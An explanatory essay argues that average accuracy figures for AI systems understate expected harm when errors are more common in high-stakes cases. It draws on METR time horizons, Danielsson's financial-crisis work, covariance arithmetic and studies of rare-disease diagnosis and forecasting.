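# Why average reliability figures understate the harm from AI errors in high-stakes moments

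## What reliability metrics measure and what they leave out

Developers and independent evaluators usually report an AI system's reliability as an average, the fraction of test cases it gets right. This number is useful for comparing two systems or following one over time, but it is a poorer guide to how much damage the system's mistakes will do. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, and a system may make more mistakes in the cases where they do the most harm. If it does, people who rely on the average will underestimate the harm. Economists who study financial crises have made this argument most sharply, but its logic also applies outside finance. The argument is about ordinary mistakes, not misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

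### Two choices inside every average

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that many developers share, and a benchmark score is usually the accuracy on that set or an average of partial marks. Evaluators choose which cases to include and how much each one counts. They tend to pick cases that resemble typical use or that are easy to mark, and by default they weight every case equally. A score that uses typical cases and equal weights is an average-case metric.

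Suppose a driver uses a navigation app for 1,000 trips and it picks a bad route on 20 of them, which makes it 98% accurate. On 990 of the trips the driver is going to work or to the shops, and a bad route wastes ten minutes. On the other ten, somebody in the car needs a hospital, and a bad route could be fatal. The stakes of a trip are the loss that follows if the app errs on it. The hospital trips are high-stakes moments, meaning cases or short periods in which the stakes are far above their usual level. A version of the app that errs on 20 shopping trips has the same 98% accuracy as one that errs on ten shopping trips and all ten hospital trips.

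The two versions differ in expected harm, which is the average, over all cases, of the stakes multiplied by the probability of error. A trip adds a lot to expected harm when a mistake is likely and would do serious harm, but accuracy reflects only how likely the mistake is.

The choice of test cases can distort a reliability figure as much as equal weighting does. Suppose the developer tested the app on a year of ordinary traffic, and then a wildfire closes half the roads and a whole town tries to drive out in one evening. The gap between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use is called distribution shift. The fire is also a crisis, a high-stakes moment that affects many cases at once, since every driver in town may get the same bad route. Such evenings belong to the tail, the rare and extreme end of the range of outcomes, and a random sample of ordinary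 days will probably include none of them. Leaving them out matters more when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total.

The mix of cases can change an average a lot even when the system stays the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's own coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) on real research work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that serves models to users. They would average 52% on a test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of task, and about 74% on one with nine monitoring tasks for every coding task. The breakdown OpenAI published is more informative than a single figure, but it sorts tasks by kind of work. Readers who want to know how the agents do on tasks where failure causes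 serious harm still have to guess which tasks those are.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify, whereas tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks and sometimes have goals that change halfway through. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calls this a selection bias, because messy tasks are excluded when a machine has to mark the answers. He is writing about forecasts of AI progress, but the point applies equally to claims of reliability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its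 own index of AI capabilities. The test covered ordinary office work and gives no error rate for emergencies, but it shows that a high benchmark score can fail to carry over even to a normal working day.

### How evaluators report reliability now

The best-known measure of what leading systems can do reliably comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a time horizon is the length of task that a system should complete at a stated rate of success. Length here means the time a human expert needs, however long the machine takes. For most tasks METR hires skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI system on the tasks, typically six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the probability of success falls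 as tasks get longer. The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amount to this:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the probability of success, *h* is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, and *β* is how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. The 50% time horizon is *h*. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than *h*.

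A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* from Blockchain.News. So the model looks suitable for tasks of two working days if its user can accept failure half the time, but only for tasks of about three hours if the user can accept failure one time in five.

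Neither METR's 50% figure nor its 80% figure measures how much harm a failure does. Both come from one curve through the same set of results. Moving from 50% to 80% only sets a stricter standard, which the model meets on shorter tasks, and doesn't add tasks where more is at risk. METR's tasks have rather little at risk, as METR has acknowledged. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. One entry is "Unpunishing", meaning that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes heavily.

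A failure rate of one in five would be far too high for most high-stakes uses, so the obvious figure to ask for is the 99% horizon, the length of task a model completes 99% of the time. METR declines to publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could swing the result. Extending the fitted curve from 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That estimate is unreliable, because the 16-hour figure is itself a lower bound (METR calls measurements above it unreliable with these tasks) and a fitted curve is least trustworthy near its ends. It still gives a sense of how much more reliable a model that can complete 16-hour tasks would have to be before it could do them unsupervised.

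A 50% success rate can average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a two-hour task therefore cannot tell from the average whether GPT-5 is almost certain to succeed, almost certain to fail, or somewhere in between. The horizon also does not show whether the tasks GPT-5 always fails are the ones where failure would do serious harm.

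METR has since published measurements from a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. They appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new suite improves the average by including harder cases, but a task can be easy and still have high stakes, such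 as reading a dosage off a label.

### Danielsson's argument

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, studies systemic risk, the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the lecture slides for a chapter of his course on the global financial system, Danielsson (2026) argues that averages mislead in a crisis because "Reliability is lowest when the stakes are highest". In his account, people come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, but it learns little from those times about rare, extreme outcomes, in which nobody knows how banks and governments will react. It therefore has the least relevant information when people need it most. He adds that financial authorities that adopt the same AI as the banks they supervise will share the banks' blind spots.

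Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argued that AI suits the day-to-day control of many similar events, such as fraud checks, but struggles to prevent systemic crises. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, placed tasks along a spectrum, from those with ample data and stable rules, where mistakes do little harm, to those involving events that a regulator may see once in a career. They cite a database of crises in which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. On this account, the financial events that do the most harm also leave the fewest examples to learn from.

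Danielsson suggests in another slide that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care about survival on the remaining day, when a crisis is approaching. A system that predicted a bank's behaviour correctly on every day but that one would have an average accuracy of 99.9%, despite failing on the only day that could have ruined the bank.

The stakes of an error can also change with the circumstances, so an error such as a late payment can't be assigned a fixed level of stakes. Danielsson argues that in a cyber attack, the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. The state of the system matters for accidental faults too. A missing payment is a nuisance for the operations department on a calm day, but on a day like 1 October 2008, shortly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, other banks may take it as a sign of insolvency and stop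 lending to the sender.

Danielsson calls the whole pattern wrong-way risk, a finance term for an exposure that is largest when the thing relied on is weakest. Suppose an investor holds bonds of a small country's government and buys insurance against default from that country's biggest bank. In good years, the bank is sound and the investor has nothing to claim. If the government defaults, the bank suddenly owes the investor a large sum, and it is probably close to failure itself because it also held a lot of government bonds. An investor who had checked the bank's record of paying its debts would have found nothing wrong. A foreign insurer with no such bonds might also fail one day, but there is no particular reason it would fail just when the investor had a claim. In Danielsson's use of the term, the AI system corresponds to the local bank.

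His slide supports the claim with reasons but gives no error rates. The reasons come from finance, which has unusually few bad days to learn from, whereas an emergency department sees heart attacks every week. How far the claim holds outside finance, or even within it, would have to be measured, and it helps to be clear about what to measure.

### Three claims that travel together

The case against average reliability figures combines the claims that errors rise with stakes, that averages hide this rise, and that giving severe cases more weight cannot fully fix the problem when the crisis is new. People tend to make these claims together, but each can be true while the others are false.

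One can test the claim that a system makes more errors when the stakes are higher by sorting cases by how much harm a mistake would do and comparing the error rates. The claim could easily be false for a given system, because developers may put most of their effort into the dangerous cases. A navigation app, for example, may do better on hospital trips than on shopping trips because mapmakers take care to get hospitals right.

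An average reliability figure doesn't show how errors vary with stakes. This is a problem with reporting, and it remains even if errors are less common when the stakes are high. If a navigation app that is right 98% of the time errs less often on trips to hospital, a driver who sees only the 98% will expect too much harm rather than too little. If errors instead rise steeply with stakes, an evaluator can make that visible by publishing a separate error rate for severe cases.

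An evaluator who accepts that errors rise with stakes and that averages hide this might try to correct for it by weighting, say by counting each hospital trip as heavily as a hundred shopping trips. This works if the test set contains enough hospital trips, but it can't account for the wildfire evacuation, because the test set doesn't include one. The test has this gap even if the app would have guided everyone out safely, because nobody could have learned that from the test. Someone could still regard weighting as a complete fix, at least in a field like emergency medicine, where severe cases recur in much the same form. Danielsson and Uthemann think finance is at the opposite extreme. Crises there share a few deep causes, such as heavy borrowing, but the details a regulator would have to act on are different each time, and in 2008 it became clear only afterwards which data had mattered.

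## How a link between errors and stakes multiplies expected harm

People who know how often a system errs and how much is at stake on average usually estimate the harm by multiplying the two. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, teaches a version of this in *Definition of Risk*, which describes multiplying the threat, the vulnerability to it and the consequences as a widely used approach. Insurers have traditionally multiplied the expected number of claims by their expected size. *Connecting actuarial judgment to probabilistic learning techniques with graph theory* (2020) explains that they justify this by assuming that the two are independent. If errors are more likely when the stakes are higher, the multiplication leaves out a term that can be much larger than the estimate itself.

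### The missing term

Suppose instead that 99.9% of the navigation app's trips are routine, and a bad route on those trips causes one unit of harm, such as a ten-minute delay. The other 0.1% take place in crises such as the wildfire evacuation, where a bad route causes 10,000 units of harm. The app errs on 1% of routine trips and 30% of crisis trips.

The average error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 30%, or 1.03%, so the app is 98.97% accurate. The average stakes are 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 11 units. Multiplying the averages gives 0.113 units of harm per trip. Adding up the two kinds of trip separately gives the true expected harm:

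$$0.999 \times 1 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.30 = 3.01$$

This is about 27 times the estimate. To see where the difference comes from, write *s* for the stakes of a trip, *p* for the probability that the app errs on it, and a bar for an average over all trips. Each trip's stakes are the average plus a deviation from it, and so is its error probability. Multiplying the two sums gives

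$$s\,p = \bar{s}\,\bar{p} + \bar{s}\,(p-\bar{p}) + \bar{p}\,(s-\bar{s}) + (s-\bar{s})(p-\bar{p})$$

Now average this over all trips. The two middle terms vanish, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

$$\text{expected harm} = \bar{s}\,\bar{p} + \mathrm{Cov}(s,p)$$

The last term is the covariance of errors and stakes, which is the average product of their deviations from their averages. It is positive when errors are more common at higher stakes. With only two kinds of trip, it equals the product of the share of crisis trips, the share of routine trips, the gap in stakes and the gap in error rates. Here that is 0.001 × 0.999 × 9,999 × 0.29, or 2.90, and adding the 0.113 gives 3.01 again.

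Danielsson's claim about AI in crises is, in effect, that the covariance between errors and stakes is positive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) likewise defines wrong-way risk by a positive correlation.

The covariance can be large even when the link between errors and stakes looks weak. Suppose the developer logged every trip, marked each route as good or bad, and computed the ordinary correlation between errors and stakes, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation would be about 0.09, which an analyst might well dismiss as negligible, but it would multiply the harm by 27 because the stakes vary so much from trip to trip.

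### Counting each case by what it puts at risk

Dividing expected harm by average stakes gives the stakes-weighted error rate, in which each trip counts in proportion to how much is at stake. For the app this is 3.01 / 11, or 27.4%, compared with an ordinary error rate of 1.03%. Only one trip in a thousand is a crisis trip, but these trips carry 91% of the total stakes, so their 30% error rate largely determines the weighted rate. The average bad route causes 293 units of harm, although the average trip has 11 units at stake.

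Medical researchers use a related measure. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes "weighted accuracy", which weights errors by the harm they cause, and gives the example of syphilis testing, where a missed case is 10 to 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. The ratio may be larger for breast cancer. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) put the average malpractice payment for a missed cancer at close to $1 million and the follow-up care after a false alarm at about $1,200. The $1 million figure covers only litigated cases, and payments are a rough stand-in for harm to patients. Still, stakes clearly differ by a factor of hundreds in some real cases.

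Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend expected cost as the measure for every classification task. They treat the ordinary error rate as the special case in which all errors are weighted equally.

An evaluator who has separate error rates for routine and crisis trips does not need to weight errors by their stakes, because multiplying the error rate by the stakes gives the exact expected harm within a group whose stakes are constant. Similarly, if some professions face both more claims and larger ones, an insurer will misprice its policies if it multiplies the average claim frequency by the average claim size across all professions. It may avoid this by pricing each profession separately.

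When errors differ in size, an average can hide harm even if every case has the same stakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies systems whose reliability varies sharply between tasks, and assumes that large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones. If one app always causes a 20-minute delay and another causes delays of 10 or 30 minutes equally often, their average delay is the same. But if harm grows with the square of the delay, the uneven app does 25% more harm. The square is a modelling assumption, but the uneven app also does more harm under any other rule in which harm grows faster than the size of the error.

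### When a better score means more harm

Suppose the developer releases an update that cuts the app's routine errors from 1% to 0.5% but raises its crisis errors from 30% to 40%. Accuracy improves from 98.97% to 99.46%, but expected harm rises by a third, from 3.01 to 4.00 units per trip. Multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes would wrongly show harm nearly halving, from 0.113 to 0.059. The ten-point rise in crisis errors outweighs the half-point fall in routine errors because crisis trips carry about ten times the total stakes of routine trips, so each point of crisis error does about ten times as much harm.

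An example with invented numbers can prove that higher accuracy does not guarantee less harm, but it can't show how often real updates improve accuracy without reducing harm. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticised the use of threat × vulnerability × consequence to set priorities for defence against terrorism. They pointed out that correlations missing from the formula can reverse its rankings. They answered the objection that anybody can produce a reversal by inventing numbers by noting that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also found the formula inadequate for terrorism, where the three factors influence one another, although it rated the department's models of floods and earthquakes as near the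 state of the art.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real models. The researchers gave 20 language models 15,000 questions. Half had answers, and the models should have declined the rest, some of which rested on false premises. To set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, the researchers had language models compare questions four at a time and pick those where a failure would matter most and least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on 25 people's judgments. A model gained one point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, lost two for a needless refusal, and lost the question's penalty for a wrong answer.

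Google's Gemini 3 Flash handled 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 76% correctly. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher when mistakes were weighted by severity, with 0.820 against 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions, compared with 16% for Gemini 3 Flash, but refused more questions needlessly. The ranking reversed at least partly because wrong answers and refusals were penalized differently. The reversal doesn't show that either model's errors cluster on the questions where mistakes are most serious.

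### When the average overstates harm

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the developer has put most of its effort into emergencies, so the app errs on 0.1% of crisis trips but 1% of routine ones. Expected harm is then 0.020 units per trip, while multiplying the averages gives 0.110, about 5.5 times the true figure.

| Version of the app | Routine errors | Crisis errors | Accuracy | Product of averages | Expected harm | Stakes-weighted error rate |
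|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 30% | 98.97% | 0.113 | 3.01 | 27.4% |
| Updated | 0.5% | 40% | 99.46% | 0.059 | 4.00 | 36.4% |
| Careful in crises | 1% | 0.1% | 99.00% | 0.110 | 0.020 | 0.18% |

The original app and the careful one differ in accuracy by 0.03 percentage points and in expected harm by a factor of 150.

In insurance, the number of claims and their size usually seem to be negatively linked. Blier-Wong (2026) describes this as typical in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, and *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) found such a link in property insurance data. The number of claims on a policy is only loosely comparable to an AI system's error rate, so this gives little reason to expect a negative link for AI, but it does show that insurers can't assume the link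 is positive. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables many organisations use to rank hazards by frequency and severity, and concluded that when the two are negatively correlated, the tables can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A developer can push the covariance down by having a system decline when it is unsure and the stakes are high. Lei and colleagues work out when a model should answer. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *L* and a needless refusal costs *C*, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least

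$$\frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

With *L* at 10,000 and *C* at 2, the model needs to be 99.97% sure before it answers. A system that followed this rule would rarely give a wrong answer in a crisis. But a driver trying to escape a fire needs some route, and an app that offers none may do almost as much harm as one that offers a bad route. Raising *C* to 9,000 to reflect the harm of a refusal lowers the threshold to 10%. When Lei and colleagues raised *C* from 2 to 16 or more, the ranking of their 20 models also changed substantially.

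Measurements of the link between errors and stakes can differ in direction even within one field. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about medical images, and measured how much of the workload a system could take on while keeping its error rate at or below a set limit. It then weighted the questions by potential harm, with the most serious counting nine times as much as the least. At a limit of 20%, the weighting roughly halved the share a system could take on for one set of images and slightly raised it for another. Only data on a particular system and its uses can show whether the covariance is positive or negative.

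### Harm compared with the alternative

Whether to use a system depends on how its expected harm compares with that of the alternative. Ferrer and colleagues recommend reporting a system's error penalty next to that of a naive system that ignores its inputs, since 90% accuracy is poor if always giving the same answer would be right 95% of the time. For a decision to deploy, the natural comparison is with whoever does the job now, usually people.

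People also make more mistakes under pressure. In experiments in the United States and India, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid people for performance, with rewards from small to very large relative to their usual pay (*Large stakes and big mistakes*, 2009). Very high rewards made performance worse, with some exceptions. This is only suggestive, because the stakes were prizes rather than danger to others. Engineers who assess nuclear plants build a similar effect into their calculations. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe a method that multiplies a standard human error rate to reflect eight influences on performance, with separate multipliers for degraded and severely degraded conditions.

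The comparison is a difference of two expected harms:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}\,(\bar{p}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{p}_{\text{people}}) + \mathrm{Cov}(s, p_{\text{AI}}) - \mathrm{Cov}(s, p_{\text{people}})$$

A negative Δ favours the AI system. Comparing average error rates is enough if the two covariances are equal, which would happen if people's errors rose with the stakes as steeply as the system's.

Suppose drivers who choose their own routes err on 2% of routine trips and 20% of crisis trips. They make twice as many errors as the original app but cause less harm, 2.02 units per trip compared with 3.01. If they err on 40% of crisis trips instead, they cause 4.02 units per trip, and the app is safer even though its accuracy understates its harm by a factor of 27. A misleading average is therefore a reason to measure further, but it isn't enough to conclude that people would do better.

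Evaluators have to measure how often the system and the people err on the same severe cases, under the conditions of a real crisis. For the app, those conditions include drivers who are frightened and short of time, and road data that may be out of date. Precise figures for the frequency and severity of crises may matter less. In the version where drivers err on 20% of crisis trips, the app remains the more harmful choice unless crises are a hundred times rarer or milder than assumed. If somebody can recognise a crisis in time, drivers could also use the app for routine trips and their own judgment in crises, which would reduce the harm to 2.01.

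The formula for Δ assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it. This assumption may fail in a crisis. An app that sends a whole town down one blocked road also creates a traffic jam, while drivers who choose badly on their own may choose different roads. An evaluator would then have to measure the stakes separately for the app and for the drivers, including the extra harm from many people making the same mistake at once.

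## Why high-stakes moments tend to be the ones a system gets wrong

Unlike a person, a navigation app doesn't get clumsy under pressure. It computes a route to the hospital the same way it computes a route to the shops. If it errs more often on hospital trips, the stakes alone can't be the reason, and something else must make those trips both more dangerous and harder to get right. Dangerous cases may be rare in the training data, or the event that makes them dangerous may also change how the world works. People may behave differently under stress, an opponent may attack when an error would do the most harm, and users may save their hardest questions for the system. Each of these five explanations depends on conditions that hold only in some fields.

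### Novel cases and grave cases

Most of these explanations depend on novelty. A system tends to err more on cases unlike those it learned from, but this matters for expected harm only if those cases also have high stakes. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) compares two heart conditions. A heart attack from a blocked artery is grave but common, so a large hospital dataset contains plenty of examples. Giant cell myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart muscle, is at least as urgent. Myocarditis can look like a heart attack, with chest pain and similar blood results, although the arteries are open. Azhir and colleagues expect a system tuned to typical patients to do well on the heart attack and fail on the myocarditis. Other novel cases have low stakes. For example, a navigation app may get a new one-way street wrong for weeks and delay each driver by two minutes.

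An average therefore misleads more when novel cases and grave cases overlap more. Suppose again that 0.1% of the app's trips are crisis trips, with 10,000 times the usual stakes. In all three cases below, the app errs on 30% of novel trips and 1% of familiar ones. If every crisis trip is novel and every routine trip is familiar, the stakes-weighted error rate is 27.4%, as before. If half the crisis trips are familiar instead, perhaps because the same valley floods every spring, the rate is about 14%. If one trip in 1,000 is novel among both crisis and routine trips, it is 1.03%, the same as the ordinary error rate.

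### Rarity in training

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is on the training examples. The loss is usually an average over those examples, so it has the same equal weighting as an average-case metric. Azhir and colleagues trace the neglect of unusual patients to this average. If a fraction *π* of patients have a rare condition and *θ* stands for the parameters, the loss is

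$$L(\theta) = (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{common}}(\theta) + \pi\,L_{\text{rare}}(\theta)$$

Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, gives that direction:

$$\nabla L = (1-\pi)\,\nabla L_{\text{common}} + \pi\,\nabla L_{\text{rare}}$$

If one patient in 1,000 has the rare condition and the two groups' slopes are equally steep, the rare group has 1/999 as much influence on the parameters as the common group. Azhir and colleagues present this ratio, *π*/(1 − *π*), as a general upper limit on the rare group's relative influence, but the limit holds only while the slope for rare cases is no steeper than the slope for common ones. That is plausible early in training. Once the model gets the common cases right, their slope flattens, and the relative influence of the rare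 cases it still gets wrong increases.

The effect then depends on whether the two groups need different values of the same parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter, common patients need it to be 0, rare patients need it to be 1, and the loss for each group is the squared distance from the value it needs. The average loss is lowest when the parameter equals *π*. If *π* is 0.001, the parameter is 0.001 away from the right value for common patients and 0.999 away from the right value for rare ones. Training for longer won't help, because the loss is already at its minimum. Azhir and colleagues derive more generally that as *π* approaches zero, the trained model approaches the one that would suit the common patients alone.

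If the two groups depend on separate parameters, rarity only slows the learning down. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, worked through a simple version of this case. Under gradient descent, the plain step-by-step method just described, the distance between a group's parameter and its best value after *t* steps is

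$$w_t = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_0$$

Here *w*₀ is the starting distance, *α* is the step size and *π*ₖ is the group's share of the data. With *α* at 1, the distance for a group with 99.9% of the data shrinks by 99.9% after one step. The distance for a group with 0.1% of the data also shrinks toward zero, but 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps and 1% after about 4,600.

Kunstner and colleagues also showed that a different training method can shrink the gap. They took a standard set of handwritten digit images and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that half the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half. Adam, a method widely used for language models, made progress on both halves because the size of its steps depends much less on how common a class is. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent.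 But these results only concern errors on the training images, and a model that fits five examples of a rare disease perfectly can still misdiagnose a new patient.

Rarity matters little when rare cases follow the same rules as common ones, because what a system learns from the common cases also applies to the rare ones. A developer can also collect more examples of the rare cases, if they exist. For an emergency that hospitals see every week, this mostly takes effort.

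### Whether current models still fail on rare cases

The largest models now recall many obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions, which they had to answer from memory. The questions came from disagreements among web pages that training-data filters would normally discard. Each question, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, had at least two documented answers. The three strongest models gave no correct answer, or included a wrong one, on only 2% to 3% of the questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, this failure rate fell from 81% for the smallest model to 8.5% for the largest.

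Even the best model gave all the documented answers only 52% of the time, and on nearly all the other questions it gave only one. A doctor who asks what could explain a set of symptoms has probably already thought of the first possibility, so the second may be more useful. The test may also overstate the models' performance, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported each answer, which rules out the most obscure facts.

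Diagnosis is a harder test because the model has to recognise a rare disease from indirect signs. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) sorted diseases by how common they are and measured how often a language model's first suggestion was right. Accuracy was highest for diseases that affect between one and nine people in 100,000 and fell to almost zero for the rarest. A simpler program that matches a patient's symptoms against disease descriptions did about equally well at every level of rarity. This suggests that the language model fails on the rarest diseases at least partly because it depends on frequent examples, and not simply because those diseases are harder to diagnose from their symptoms.

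*MIMIC-RD* (2026), which drew its cases from real clinical notes, also found that language models did badly at diagnosing rare diseases, although earlier work had reported better results. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four models did well on a common lung disease but were much weaker and less consistent on a rare disease that affects several organs. It tested only one disease of each kind, so the gap could reflect the difficulty of the particular disease as well as its rarity. The models had trouble weighing the evidence even when they had complete information on a patient.

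Rarity doesn't always lower accuracy. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, nine out of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in a set of radiology teaching cases. Rare diseases made up 46% of that set, compared with 9% of a second set from real clinics. Teachers may choose rare cases because they look distinctive, and published teaching material may cover them unusually well. A disease that is rare in hospitals can therefore be common in the training data, and a model's accuracy depends on how common it is there.

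*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in this area as fragmented. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a broader survey, concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on uncommon knowledge. The rare-disease results alone don't show that errors rise with stakes, because many rare diseases are mild and many common ones are deadly.

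### Events that break the pattern

A wildfire raises the stakes of every trip out of town. It also closes some roads and jams others, so the travel times a navigation app learned on ordinary evenings no longer hold. The same event makes errors more harmful and more likely. This change in conditions is a different problem from rarity. A drive to the hospital at three in the morning may be rare in the data, but the roads work as they do on any other night.

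Language models lose accuracy when the world differs from their training data, even without a crisis. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared the years of models' training text and test text in three collections. In all three, the models did best when the years were close. They got worse as the gap widened, and faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for any model in everyday use.

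*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared pairs of models, one trained on the same kind of prompts as the test and one trained on a different kind. When the prompts came from different groups of users or different regions, the mismatched model gave the worse answer in nearly 90% of comparisons and the better one in 1% or 2%. When the prompts differed only in date, its answer was worse in 44% of comparisons and better in 37%. The three models were small by current standards (7 to 14 billion parameters), and the shifts were everyday ones that involved no particular danger.

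Weather forecasting comes closer to a real test, because record heat is both dangerous and outside the range of past data. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains why people expected AI to forecast it poorly. Traditional models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere that stay the same when the temperature passes a record, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. According to an earlier global assessment of AI forecasts, such models are structurally limited when conditions are unprecedented.

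The models in that assessment gave a single forecast for each place and time. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, which hides the extreme ones. Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's high will be 38 °C and a 20% chance that it will be 43 °C. The average is 39 °C, so the forecast doesn't show the 20% chance of breaking the local record of 41 °C.

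*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes forecast extreme heat better than the physics-based system in operational use, and missed far fewer of the records. The AI models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, but not enough to make them worse than the physics-based system. Because the paper compared the two methods on the same days, it doesn't show whether the AI models do worse on record days than on ordinary ones.

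AI may handle record heat because the air follows the same physics as on any other day. When an event produces extreme values but leaves the relationships between them unchanged, a system that has learned those relationships has a fair chance of being right.

### People who react

People change their behaviour in response to forecasts and rules. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control behaviour. For example, regulators require banks to hold capital as a cushion against losses, and a bank with more capital should be safer. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) points out that some of the banks that appeared to have the most capital before 2008 failed because that capital turned out to be illusory or too small. A model that had learned to treat reported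 capital as a sign of safety would have rated those banks highly.

The Lucas critique is that people's decisions depend on the policies they live under, so data gathered under one policy can be misleading about the effects of another. Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate it with the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. When governments tried to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, workers and firms changed how they negotiated wages and set prices. The pattern broke down, and further stimulus raised inflation without reducing unemployment.

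A financial crisis changes behaviour even when policy stays the same. Danielsson's *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* describes two regimes, in which banks seek profit on 999 days and survival on the thousandth. On ordinary days, banks lend, borrow and trade for many unrelated reasons. When their survival is in doubt, they all hoard cash and sell what they can at the same time. Banks that act quickly can limit their losses. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its obligations, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses, while Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $5.5 billion.

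The figure of one day in 1,000 is rough. Danielsson starts from the typical OECD country's one crisis year in 43 and adds that the intense phase is short. One day in 1,000 is about 16 days of acute crisis every 43 years. If crises arrived at random, on average once every 43 years, ten years of data from one country would contain none nearly 80% of the time. Pooling data from 43 countries would give about one crisis a year, but each crisis differs in its details from earlier ones.

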